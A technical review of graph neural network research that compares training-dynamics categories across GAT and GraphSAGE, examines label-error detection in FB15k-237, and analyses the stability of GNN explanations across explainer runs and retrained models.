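Zhao and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 64 hidden units on Cora's standard split. GAT and GraphSAGE both reached an accuracy of 0.780, compared with 0.801 for GCN and 0.569 for an MLP. The categories for the whole graph of 2,708 papers looked very different for the two equally accurate models:

| Category | GAT | GraphSAGE |
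|---|---|---|
| Easy | 115 | 1,296 |
| Hard | 223 | 57 |
| Ambiguous | 2,370 | 1,355 |

They also plotted the categories against the data scores. GAT did particularly badly on papers whose words and neighbours were atypical of their topic, while GraphSAGE learned some of these papers. This would fit GraphSAGE's design, which keeps a paper's own words separate from its neighbours', but the pattern was judged by eye from a scatter plot.

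On Cora, two models with identical accuracy differ by a factor of 11 in the number of easy nodes. This is surprising because Seedat and colleagues, who introduced the categories, wanted a sorting that stays consistent across models with similar performance, and reported that theirs was more consistent than the alternatives they tested.

The median explains part of this. At most half the nodes can have a $v_{al}$ below it, so at most 1,354 of Cora's papers can be easy or hard. GraphSAGE has 1,353, one short of the limit. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the model from its number of ambiguous papers, because even a network that gave every paper a probability near 0.99 would have half the graph in that category. The median also differs between models, so each has a different threshold for "low" $v_{al}$. The limit hardly affects GAT. Only 338 of its papers are easy or hard, so about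 a thousand more have a low enough $v_{al}$ but an average probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

The hard category also leaves out most of the errors. If the test accuracy holds for all the papers without training labels, each model misclassifies about 565 of them. GAT's 223 hard papers account for at most 40% of its errors, and GraphSAGE's 57 for at most 10%. Most of GraphSAGE's errors must therefore be among its ambiguous papers.

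### Different errors or different confidence

The difference in profiles might mean that GAT and GraphSAGE misclassify different papers, or that they make nearly the same predictions and GraphSAGE is more confident in them.

A difference in confidence alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a model's last layer gives the true topic a score of 2 and each of the six others a score of 0. Softmax gives the true topic a probability of $e^2/(e^2+6)$, or 0.55. Doubling every score raises the probability to 0.90 and lowers $p(1-p)$ from 0.25 to 0.09. Doubling never changes which topic scores highest, so two models could predict the same topic for every paper in Cora even if the first had almost no easy papers and the second had over a thousand.

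An experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to this case. They trained models on all of Cora's labels and tested them on the same nodes. GraphSAGE and the MLP both reached 100% accuracy, so they predicted the same topic for every node. Their profiles still differed. GraphSAGE's easy nodes formed a tight cluster, while the MLP's scores were more spread out, and for some ambiguous nodes $v_{ep}$ reached 0.25. By the identity above, a variance of 0.25 is possible only if $\bar p$ is 0.5 and $v_{al}$ is zero. The probability of the true topic must therefore have been close to 0 at half of the checkpoints and close to 1 at the other half, as would happen if the MLP suddenly learned the paper's topic midway through training.

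*Characterizing learning difficulty in graph-structured data* (Zhao, 2026), the dissertation that includes NodePro, adds two findings that support the confidence reading for GAT. The first is that all the GNNs quickly fit the 140 papers with training labels, and none of these papers were hard for any model, yet most were ambiguous for GAT and GCN. All but four were easy for GraphSAGE. GAT's ambiguous category therefore contains many papers that the model had learned without difficulty.

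The second finding concerns how accurately the models classified test papers in each predicted category. A procedure described below predicts the category. GAT correctly classified 76.6% of the papers predicted to be ambiguous for it, slightly below its overall accuracy of 78.0%, and 91.2% of those predicted to be easy. The predicted category therefore carries some information, but "ambiguous" is a poor warning that GAT will misclassify a paper.

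Other research makes it plausible that GATs have low confidence. *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022) found that GATs were generally under-confident, meaning that their predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied. The only exception was on the co-authorship network Physics. *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2022) found that the mismatch between probability and accuracy also depends on the design, and that on Cora it was smaller for GAT than for GCN. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) still seeks to correct under-confidence in both designs, with Cora among its test graphs. These results do not settle how GAT's confidence compares with GraphSAGE's.

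GraphSAGE may have the opposite problem. Most of its training papers were easy, but most of its test papers were ambiguous. Zhao suggests in the dissertation that GraphSAGE was overconfident on the training papers because it had overfitted to such a small set.

A second pair of nearly equal models comes from Credit, a graph of 3,000 bank customers in which the task is to predict credit status. GCN reached an accuracy of 0.613 and GraphSAGE 0.614. GCN had the most easy customers of the three GNNs and the fewest hard ones, while 834 of GraphSAGE's 1,000 test customers were ambiguous. Here the categories were a poor guide to errors:

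| Accuracy on Credit, by predicted category | Hard | Ambiguous | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.769 | 0.540 | 0.751 |
| GAT | 0.521 | 0.602 | 0.594 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.650 | 0.612 | 0.623 |

GCN was slightly more accurate on its hard customers than on its easy ones, but few customers were hard for any of the three models. GAT had the most, with 71. GraphSAGE was about equally accurate on easy, ambiguous and hard customers. The categories tracked accuracy better on BitcoinAlpha, a network of trading accounts that rate each other's trustworthiness. GAT correctly classified 96.6% of its easy accounts there and 54.4% of its ambiguous ones.

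### Predicting the profile of a new node

The training scores require a node's true label, so NodePro cannot compute them for a node whose label is unknown. Instead, it uses the trained model's representations to find the ten known nodes most similar to the new node, and predicts the category that is most common among them. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that between 58.7% and 95.1% of these predictions matched the categories computed from the test labels, across four models and three graphs.

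The procedure in the 2025 version searched existing nodes in the graph, while the dissertation's procedure searches only training nodes. An existing node's category depends on its label, which would be unavailable in practice for any node outside the training set. The results changed little for most combinations, but they collapsed for two of those on Cora.

| Share of categories predicted correctly | 2025 | 2026, training nodes only |
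|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 0.749 | 0.773 |
| GAT, Cora | 0.793 | 0.830 |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 0.839 | 0.218 |
| MLP, Cora | 0.752 | 0.092 |
| MLP, Credit | 0.587 | 0.672 |
| GAT, BitcoinAlpha | 0.846 | 0.982 |

For GraphSAGE, only four of the 140 training papers were ambiguous and none were hard, so at least six of any ten neighbours are easy. The vote therefore predicts "easy" for every test paper, which is correct for the 21.8% that are actually easy.

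This share is hard to reconcile with the earlier count of 1,296 easy papers in the whole graph, which the dissertation repeats. If 136 training papers and 218 of the 1,000 test papers were easy, about 60% of the remaining 1,568 papers would have to be easy too. The later figures may come from a different run, or from a median over a different set of nodes. The size of the gap between GAT and GraphSAGE is therefore less certain than the exact counts make it appear.

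The dissertation also reports zero accuracy for hard test papers on Cora. These zeros must stand for empty groups, because no test paper can be predicted to be hard if no training paper is hard, but the dissertation describes them as a failure of the models. Another conclusion from 2025 no longer holds. Zhao and colleagues took it as a sign of overfitting that the MLP had the highest accuracy on Credit but the least predictable categories. In the new results, the MLP's categories are the most predictable of the four models, although the text still repeats the old conclusion.

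Seedat and colleagues found that ambiguous examples form their own clusters, but hard examples look too much like easy ones for similarity to separate them reliably. They therefore tried to identify only the ambiguous examples when given new data at deployment.

### Flipped labels in a knowledge graph

Zhao and colleagues also used NodePro to look for errors in data. They turned the 272,115 training triples of the knowledge graph FB15k-237 into nodes and joined two nodes if their triples shared an entity. They replaced an entity at random in 1% of the triples, labelled those triples false, and labelled the rest true. Then they flipped the labels of 30% of the nodes and trained GraphSAGE to predict the labels. They used looser thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 for $\bar p$.

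Of the resulting nodes, 34.9% were easy, 50% ambiguous and 15.1% hard. The easy and hard nodes together again made up half, the most that the median cutoff allows. Of the hard nodes, 97.3% had a flipped label, and these made up 48.9% of all flipped nodes. One example is the triple that credits Carter Burwell with the music of *Velvet Goldmine*, a true fact now labeled "false".

These numbers are well above the 30% that a random selection would achieve, but selecting every triple labelled false is a much stronger baseline. Out of every 1,000 triples, 990 are true and 10 are corrupted. Flipping 30% of the labels marks 297 true triples as false and leaves seven corrupted triples labelled false. Of the 304 triples now labelled false, 297 (97.7%) have flipped labels, and these make up 99% of all the flipped labels. This baseline needs no model, yet it matches NodePro's precision and finds twice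 as many of the errors.

Without the flipped labels, no node was hard, not even the 1% with a wrong entity. Zhao and colleagues explain that the network then learns the corrupted triples as a separate class. A hard node is therefore one whose label conflicts with what the model has learned, which does not necessarily mean that the fact is false. False facts recorded as true matter most in a real knowledge graph, but they made up only about three triples in 1,000 in this experiment, and there is no separate result for them.

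### Separating the design from the run

GAT and GraphSAGE may disagree on a node because their architectures differ or because they were trained in separate runs, since two runs of the same architecture can also disagree. The 80 checkpoints do not help separate these effects because they all come from one training run with one set of initial weights. A node can have a steady probability throughout one run and still change predicted class in the next.

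Some nodes seem to be hard for every GNN design. In the dissertation, 112 of the training customers in the Credit dataset were easy for all three GNNs and 27 were hard for all three. The shared hard customers mostly had features untypical of their class (dissimilarity scores around 0.2, compared with nearly 0 for the easiest customers) and more nodes of the other class in their wider surroundings. Neighbourhood class divergence separated the two groups much less clearly.

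*SiGMA* trained models repeatedly on whole-graph tasks to look for differences between designs. Each run used a new split and new initial weights, and every graph appeared in the test set at least 100 times. Some graphs that were hard for a GCN were easy for a GIN, and vice versa. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, GIN had the best average result on 40% of the graphs, GatedGCN on 31% and GCN on 29%. (GatedGCN learns how much of each neighbour's message to let through.) But three designs that were equally good on every graph would also each win on about a third of them by chance. With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and the shares do not include the winning margins.

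Link prediction allows a more direct comparison. Méroué and colleagues recorded which questions each run of their 12 kinds of model answered correctly. They measured the distance between two runs as the share of questions that only one run got right, out of all those that at least one got right. On FB15k-237, runs of the same kind of model formed tight groups, but two runs of the GNN NBFNet were about as far apart as runs of two different embedding models. With only one run of each kind of model, someone could easily have mistaken the effect of retraining for an effect of architecture.

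The results for their oracle, which uses the best run for each question, agree with this. It reached an MRR of 0.58 both with 20 runs of NBFNet and with 24 runs spread evenly over all 12 kinds of model. This shows that retraining one design can produce as much useful variety as changing the design. Architecture may still matter, because NBFNet was also the most accurate single model on this graph, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

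For GAT and GraphSAGE, the missing experiment is straightforward. One would train perhaps 50 runs of each on the same labelled papers, keep runs with similar accuracy, and compute the disagreement within each design and between them. For a single paper, let $a_c$ be the share of GATs that assign it to class $c$, and $b_c$ the share of GraphSAGE models that do. A GAT and a GraphSAGE model disagree on the paper with probability $1-\sum_c a_c b_c$. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two designs, $1-\sum_c a_c^2$ for GAT and $1-\sum_c b_c^2$ for GraphSAGE, leaves

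$$\Delta = \frac12\sum_c (a_c - b_c)^2$$

$\Delta$ is the extra disagreement that comes from changing the design. If 90% of the runs of both designs choose topic A and 10% choose topic B, mixed pairs and same-design pairs both disagree 18% of the time, so $\Delta$ is zero. If 90% of the GATs but only 10% of the GraphSAGE models choose topic A, and the rest choose topic B, mixed pairs disagree 82% of the time. Same-design pairs still disagree 18% of the time, so $\Delta$ is 0.64.

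A second measurement would control for confidence. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's class scores by one number, chosen so that its probabilities match its accuracy on the validation papers. This leaves every predicted class unchanged, so one could apply it at each checkpoint and then sort the papers again, using the same fixed limit on $v_{al}$ for both models instead of two medians. If the number of papers easy for GAT rose from 115 to near GraphSAGE's number while $\Delta$ stayed close to zero, the original gap would have come mostly from confidence. If $\Delta$ was large on the papers that were hard for GAT and easy for GraphSAGE, the two designs would have learned to classify different papers.

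## Comparing explanations across retrained models

Two runs that assign a paper to the same topic may have used different words or citations to do so. The usual way to look for such differences is to apply a post-hoc explainer to each trained model and compare what it marks as important. The comparison is harder than it sounds. An explainer can give different answers for a single unchanged model, and two explainers can mean different things by "important". (Networks with built-in explanations have difficulties of their own.)

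### How GNNExplainer works

*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a well-known explainer of the same name. The method leaves the trained model as it is and searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce one of its predictions. It learns two masks: $M_A$ has a number for every edge near the node in question, and $M_X$ has a number for every feature. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and the model then makes its prediction from the masked graph

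$$A' = A \odot \sigma(M_A), \qquad X' = X \odot \sigma(M_X)$$

Here $A$ holds the edges, $X$ holds the features, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. An edge with a mask value near 0 passes on almost nothing.

The masks should keep whatever best predicts the model's own output. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) writes this goal as maximising the mutual information

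$$\mathrm{MI}(Y, G') = H(Y \mid G) - H(Y \mid G')$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain the prediction $Y$ is, given either the full graph $G$ or the masked graph $G'$. The masks cannot change $H(Y \mid G)$, so the search only has to make $H(Y \mid G')$ small. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$-\ln P(\hat y \mid A', X') + \text{penalties}$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the model predicts from the full graph. The penalties favour masks that keep little and whose values are close to 0 or 1.

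This search can have several equally good answers. Suppose a Cora paper cites two other papers on the same topic. The model gives that topic a probability of 0.95 if at least one citation remains, and 1/7 if neither does. With a penalty of 0.1 for each edge kept, the loss is 0.25 with both citations, 0.15 with either one alone, and 1.95 with neither. The two masks that keep a single citation have the same loss, so the random starting values determine which citation GNNExplainer reports.

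The way features are masked can add more randomness. The formula above sets a masked feature to zero, but *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao and Zhang, 2022) describes a version of GNNExplainer that replaces it with a value drawn at random from the data.

### One model, three definitions of importance

Integrated Gradients is an explainer that involves no random choices. It raises all features together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the score $f_c$ for class $c$ along the way:

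$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The values for all features add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(0)$, so the method divides the whole change in the score among them.

Suppose a model's score is the smaller of 1 and $x_1 + x_2$, and a node has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Either feature alone is enough for the full score. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5, because the score stops rising halfway along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. A search for the smallest sufficient set, like GNNExplainer's, keeps one feature and drops the other. If we delete one feature at a time, the score stays at 1, so neither seems to matter. All three answers describe the same model correctly, so we can compare two models only if we use the same explainer for both.

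### Measuring how much two explanations overlap

Most explainers produce a score for every edge or feature, and researchers usually compare only the $k$ highest. Jaccard overlap divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items in either:

$$J(S_1, S_2) = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

Structural Hamming distance counts the edges that appear in only one of the two explanations. If one run selects edges a, b, c and d and another selects c, d, e and f, the explanations share two of six edges. Their Jaccard overlap is 1/3 and their structural Hamming distance is 4. In general, two explanations with $k$ edges each and $s$ shared edges have a Jaccard overlap of $s/(2k-s)$ and a distance of $2(k-s)$.

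Both measures need a baseline, because random sets also overlap. Two random sets of 20 words from Cora's 1,433 have an expected Jaccard overlap of about 0.007, while two random sets of six edges from 15 have an expected overlap of about 0.25. An overlap of 0.25 would therefore be strong agreement for the words but no more agreement than chance for the edges.

### Separating the model from the explainer

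To find out how much of the variation comes from the models, one can train several models and run the explainer several times on each. Let $S_{m,r}$ be the explanation of one node's prediction from run $r$ of the explainer on model $m$. The average overlaps within and between models are

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{m,\, r \neq r'}\big[J(S_{m,r}, S_{m,r'})\big], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}_{m \neq m',\, r,\, r'}\big[J(S_{m,r}, S_{m',r'})\big]$$

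Five models with five explainer runs each give 25 explanations per node, which form 50 pairs within models and 250 pairs between models. If the similarity within models, $W$, is 0.50 and the similarity between models, $B$, is 0.48, most of the variation comes from explainer noise. If $W$ is 0.95 with the same $B$, the explanations changed mainly because the models did. The 250 pairs involve only five models, so the uncertainty of $B$ depends more on the number of models than on the number of pairs.

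Isolating decision-basis multiplicity requires models that have similar accuracy and predict the same class for the node. The labelled nodes should also be the same for every model. Repeating the experiment with a second explainer shows whether the gap between $W$ and $B$ depends on the first explainer's definition of importance.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines stability as the similarity of repeated explanations for the same input and model, which corresponds to $W$. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work trained one GNN and varied only the explainer's seed, and instead retrains both the GNN and the explainer under ten seeds. Because it runs the explainer only once per model, it cannot separate variation due to the GNN from variation due to the explainer.

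*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations on five tabular datasets, both between different kinds of model and between versions of the same kind trained on different parts of the data. Because the training data differed, the second comparison does not measure explainer noise either. Explanations varied a lot when the models had fewer than 128 training examples and agreed more as the samples grew. No graph study seems to have repeated this test.

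Deciding in advance how large a difference must be to count also helps. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, compared two explainers and accepted a difference only if it exceeded three times $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations across seeds. In one comparison on molecules, a lead of 0.031 was below the threshold of 0.041.

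### Explainer noise on a fixed model

In Zhao and Zhang's 2022 study, a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes, classified a film review as positive. GNNExplainer marked "definitely win some hearts" as the reason in one run and "win academy awards" in another, although the review says the film will not win any Academy Awards.

They ran two explainers five times each on a trained GCN and measured the structural Hamming distance between the top six edges from different runs. For GNNExplainer, the average distance was 4.39 on Tree-Grid, an artificial graph of a tree with small grids attached, and 4.78 on the Mutag molecules. By the formula above, two runs shared an average of 3.8 of six edges on Tree-Grid and 3.6 on Mutag. For PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the masks for all inputs, the average distance was 1.38 on Tree-Grid and 3.42 on Mutag.

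The distance between runs also depends on $k$. On Tree-Grid, PGExplainer's runs had a distance of 1.23 for the top two edges but only 0.46 for the top four. The runs mostly found the same four edges but ranked them differently.

More recent figures for GNNExplainer look even worse. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, ran GNNExplainer five times on five sets of graphs. Three sets have a planted shape such as a house, and two consist of molecules. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many edges would differ if each run chose them at random, assuming that an explanation has as many edges as the shape or chemical group it should find.

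| Graphs | Edges that differ between runs | Estimate for random choice |
|---|---|---|
| House | 36.8% | 61% |
| Diamond | 64.0% | 64% |
| Wheel | 51.6% | 43% |
| Benzene | 72.6% | 73% |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 76.9% | 78% |

The house graphs were the only ones on which the runs agreed clearly more than random choices would. On the diamond graphs and the molecules, the explanations were also about as accurate as random ones. GNNExplainer therefore seems to have found almost nothing on these graphs, which is a different problem from finding several good explanations. One reason may be too little training. The explainer settings listed in the paper include only 20 training steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and if GNNExplainer used them too, its masks could hardly have moved from their random starting values.

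### Why perfect stability is not enough

A deterministic explainer always has a within-model overlap of 1, but it can still leave out an equally good explanation. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) studied molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups, each made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. Swapping the groups leaves the graph unchanged, so a GNN must treat them identically, and Integrated Gradients gives them equal scores.

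A list of the top ten bonds may not have room for both nitro groups. If eight other bonds rank above the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and those four tie, the list includes only two of the four, and which two depends on the order of the bonds in the file. In 6 of 25 such molecules, the top ten showed only one of the two nitro groups. Xu and colleagues checked that the other group worked equally well with the model in all six.

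Breaking ties between interchangeable edges by file order makes an explainer perfectly stable. When Xu and colleagues broke them at random instead, stability fell to 0.80, while the explanations fitted the model just as well. The file order is also the same for every retrained model, so it can make their explanations overlap more even when the models share no evidence. They suggest reporting all interchangeable edges together, which added an average of 0.43 edges per graph.

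Symmetry of this kind is common in molecules. In Mutagenicity, a standard molecular dataset, 93.4% of the graphs have some. The same problem should be rarer in citation networks that describe each paper by a long word list, because two papers seldom have identical features and surroundings.

### Overlap across seeds in GRAFT

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) compared explanations from retrained models on 13 graphs. Its method lists the 20 features a model relies on most for each class. It selects ten exemplar nodes from the class, starting with the node closest to the class's average representation and repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. It then applies Integrated Gradients to each exemplar and averages the absolute attributions.

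They trained four GNN designs with five seeds each and computed the average Jaccard overlap between the feature lists. The table shows some of the results, along with the approximate number of shared features and the model's accuracy when it received only the listed features.

| Graph and design | Jaccard overlap | Shared features out of 20 | Accuracy with listed features only |
|---|---|---|---|
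| Cora, GCN | 0.90 | 19 | 0.79 |
| Cora, GAT | 0.29 | 9 | 0.70 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.29 | 9 | 0.67 |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 0.11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Squirrel, GCN | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Squirrel, GIN | 1.00 | 20 | 0.20 |

For GAT on CiteSeer, two runs shared only about four words per topic (an overlap of 0.11), yet 20 words were enough for an accuracy of 0.73. We would expect this if many different sets of words can identify a topic. The overlap is still far above chance, because CiteSeer has 3,703 words to choose from.

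The perfect score for GIN on Squirrel means much less. Squirrel has five classes, and a model that puts every node in the same class has an accuracy of 0.20 when averaged over classes. Removing the listed features did not lower the GIN's accuracy. If no feature affected the GIN's output, all the features would tie at an importance of zero, and the top 20 could be the first 20 in the file for every seed. Sahoo and Mishra do not test this explanation.

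The 0.90 for GCN on Cora may also be unreliable. Another table in the paper gives 1.00 for the same setup. With lists of ten features, the accuracy was 0.680 for every seed. Five GCNs trained on different data splits should vary more, so these runs may have been nearly identical.

The choice of exemplars alone has a large effect. Sahoo and Mishra took one trained GCN per graph and chose the exemplars at random five times, using a simpler attribution method. The overlap between the resulting lists was 0.19 on Cora, 0.12 on CiteSeer and 0.43 on Wisconsin, a small network of web pages. On CiteSeer and Wisconsin, this was no higher than the overlap between retrained GCNs (0.29 and 0.44).

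GRAFT's own selection rule necessarily gave an overlap of 1.00 in this test, because nothing random remained once the model was fixed. Retraining changes the representations and therefore the exemplars, so the lists from two models may differ because they describe different papers. Using the same papers for every model would remove this effect. The runs also differed in their data split, which changed with the seed.

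GRAFT can detect strong dependence on a single feature. Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, then retrained the models. GRAFT ranked the feature in the top three in all 11 tests and first in nine. They acknowledge that simply counting common features would also have found it.

On Cora, an average of 5.7 features per topic appeared in the lists of at least three of the four designs, compared with fewer than one on Squirrel. This comparison used one run of each design, so it again can't separate the effect of design from that of retraining.

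### Equally accurate models of traffic scenes

Unlike GRAFT, *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) selected its models for equal accuracy. The models predict what a car will do next, such as turn left slowly. Each of the 2,131 traffic scenes is a graph, with road users as nodes and their relative distances, positions and movements on the edges.

Spieker and colleagues compared GNNs with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The tree models used data on the car and one other road user at a time, while the GNNs used the whole graph. They kept models with at least 95% of the best validation performance in their class, which included all 100 tree models but only 32 of the 116 GNNs.

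For each scene, they used SHAP to rank the features of the road user that people had marked as relevant. SHAP scores a feature by how much it changes the prediction on average when added to different combinations of other features. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

$$W_K = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features, and $S$ measures how much the features' total ranks differ. $W_K$ is 1 if all models rank the features identically.

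| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tree models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 32 GNNs | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The GNNs hardly agreed. Their $W_K$ of 0.07 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.04 between two GNNs, compared with 0.31 for the trees. Random rankings give an average $W_K$ of $1/m$, which is 0.03 for 32 models.

The higher GNN score for correct predictions may not mean better agreement. If only five models are correct on a scene, random rankings give an average score of 0.2, and if only one is correct, the score is always 1. Scores for individual scenes ranged from 0.03 to 1.00.

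Spieker and colleagues found it reassuring that models agreed better on the most important features, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. These values are weak evidence that the models agree. Kappa is meant to correct for chance, but their version assumes a random model marks half of all features as important. If GNNs picked $k$ of the 45 features at random, this kappa would be $(1 - 2k/45)^2$, which is 0.91 for one feature and 0.60 for five.

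The gap between trees and GNNs may have several causes. The tree models were closer in accuracy, all within 2% of each other. SHAP values can be exact for trees but usually involve random sampling for neural networks, and the study does not measure explainer noise separately. It reports agreement within each class of model but not between trees and GNNs.

### When the expected explanation is the wrong standard

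Many studies check explanations against an expected answer instead of comparing models. They plant a shape, called a motif, in an artificial graph, let the motif determine the label, and count how many of the motif's edges the explainer finds. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) argues that this can penalise a correct explanation, because the model may have used other valid evidence.

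*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a case in which a model never uses one of the motifs. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a cycle. A model can learn to detect houses and answer "cycle" whenever it finds none. Its accuracy is perfect, but deleting the cycle from a graph would not change its answer. An explainer that marked the cycle would score perfectly against the expected explanation but be wrong about this model. Another run might detect cycles and answer "house" by default, in which case the expected explanation would be wrong for the graphs with houses instead.

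Even a model that uses the motif may need only part of it. A house consists of a square and a triangle, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, either shape alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. Two explanations that mark different parts of the house may therefore both be right.

Faber and colleagues also warned that simple rules, such as marking the nearest neighbours, can match the expected explanation without any information about the model. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) says that randomly chosen nodes or edges can do the same on some benchmarks. Conversely, an explainer can miss the expected explanation if the model is poorly trained, because it cannot find a motif that the model has not learned.

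Their remedy was a set of artificial benchmarks with fewer alternative explanations. In one, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the expected explanation is the shortest path between the two. This works best if there is only one shortest path, because with two, an explainer could correctly report either.

Zhao and Zhang tested whether an explainer could detect a change in the evidence a model uses. They built each graph from a base, such as a tree or a wheel, and one of three motifs, which determined the label. In one training set, they attached the motifs to bases at random. In another, each motif tended to appear with a particular base, so a model could use the base as a shortcut. The model trained on the second set was 99.4% accurate on similar graphs and 76.5% accurate on graphs without the link between motif and base.

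PGExplainer did not reveal the difference between the models. Zhao and Zhang scored how well its edge weights separated the motif from the rest of the graph, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.71 for the model trained without the shortcut and 0.75 for the model trained with it. When they also required the masked graph to produce internal representations similar to those of the full graph, the score was 0.80 without the shortcut and 0.27 with it.

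Treating a low score for the shortcut model as a success is only partly right. On graphs where the base carries no information about the label, guessing among three motifs would give about 33% accuracy. The model reached 76.5%, so it must still have used the motif for many of its predictions. An explanation that always left the motif out would therefore also be wrong.

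## Why self-interpretable networks select different edges from run to run

A post-hoc explainer works on a trained model, so its results depend on which model it gets. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, ran several explainers on models trained from ten random seeds. All the models reached about 100% accuracy on one dataset and 90% on another, but the quality of the explanations varied widely between models. They concluded that a network should learn to select its evidence while it learns to classify.

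Self-interpretable GNNs score the edges of a graph and then predict from the edges with high scores. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong et al., 2025) shows that retraining changes which edges these networks select. The paper attributes this to a training objective that allows the selection to include edges that do not matter.

### How the network selects and predicts

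Most of these networks classify whole graphs, such as molecules. A typical one has three parts. The encoder is an ordinary GNN that computes a representation $h_i$ for each node. The explainer, a small MLP, turns the representations at the two ends of an edge into a score between 0 and 1:

$$m_{ij} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([h_i; h_j])\big)$$

The scores of all edges form a mask $M$, and multiplying each edge by its score gives the explanatory graph $G_s = G \odot M$. The encoder runs again on $G_s$, and the classifier predicts the label from the encoder's output. Random sampling pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 during training, but the trained network uses the scores directly, without sampling.

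Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, write the goal of training as

$$\max_{G_s}\ I(G_s; Y) - \beta R(G_s)$$

The mutual information $I(G_s;Y)$ measures how much the explanatory graph $G_s$ reveals about the label $Y$. $R$ penalises explanations that keep too much, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once $G_s$ determines the label, adding another edge does not change the mutual information, so only the penalty favours a short explanation over a long one.

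### Four ways to limit an explanation

The 2026 paper compares four designs. All of them minimise the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, but they differ in what they add to it.

Here, *GAT* refers to attention-style edge scores learned from the classification loss alone. The encoder in the main experiments is a GIN, so these models are not the GATs from the earlier comparisons.

*CAL*, from *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (2021), divides each graph into a causal part and a trivial part. One loss term trains the network to give every class the same probability when given only the trivial part. Another trains it to keep the same prediction when the trivial part is replaced with one from another graph. Both terms discourage the network from leaving relevant edges in the trivial part, but neither directly discourages it from putting irrelevant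 edges in the causal part.

*SMGNN*, from Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, penalises size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\frac{|G_s|}{|G|}$$

where $|G_s|$ is the sum of the edge scores and $|G|$ is the number of edges. In a graph with 25 edges and $\beta = 0.1$, one unnecessary edge with a score of 1 adds only 0.004 to the loss.

*GSAT*, the design that Miao and colleagues proposed, limits information instead of size. Each edge adds a penalty of $\beta$ times

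$$m \ln\frac{m}{r} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-r}$$

where $m$ is the edge's score and $r$ is a value fixed in advance. With $r = 0.7$, the expression is 0 for a score of 0.7, 0.36 for a score of 1 and 1.20 for a score of 0. Irrelevant edges therefore drift towards $r$, not towards 0, and the explanation consists of the edges that stand out above $r$. Miao and colleagues avoided a size limit because the relevant part of a graph can be small or large. The chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble, for example, range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms.

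### How a loose limit lets runs differ

Suppose a graph has 25 edges, its label depends on a ring of five of them, and the size limit allows ten edges in an explanation. The explainer must keep the ring, but it can fill the other five places with any of the remaining 20 edges, which gives 15,504 possible explanations. If the classifier ignores the extra edges, all of these explanations lead to the same correct prediction, so the classification loss does not favour any of them. Randomness in training then determines which edges a run adds.

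The table shows how much two runs would agree if each filled its spare places at random. The distance is again the structural Hamming distance.

| Edges kept | Average number shared | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.05 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 |

With a limit of ten, the two runs have a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.45 even if both are 100% accurate. The last row shows why consistency alone is not a good goal, since networks that keep every edge select identical edges without explaining anything.

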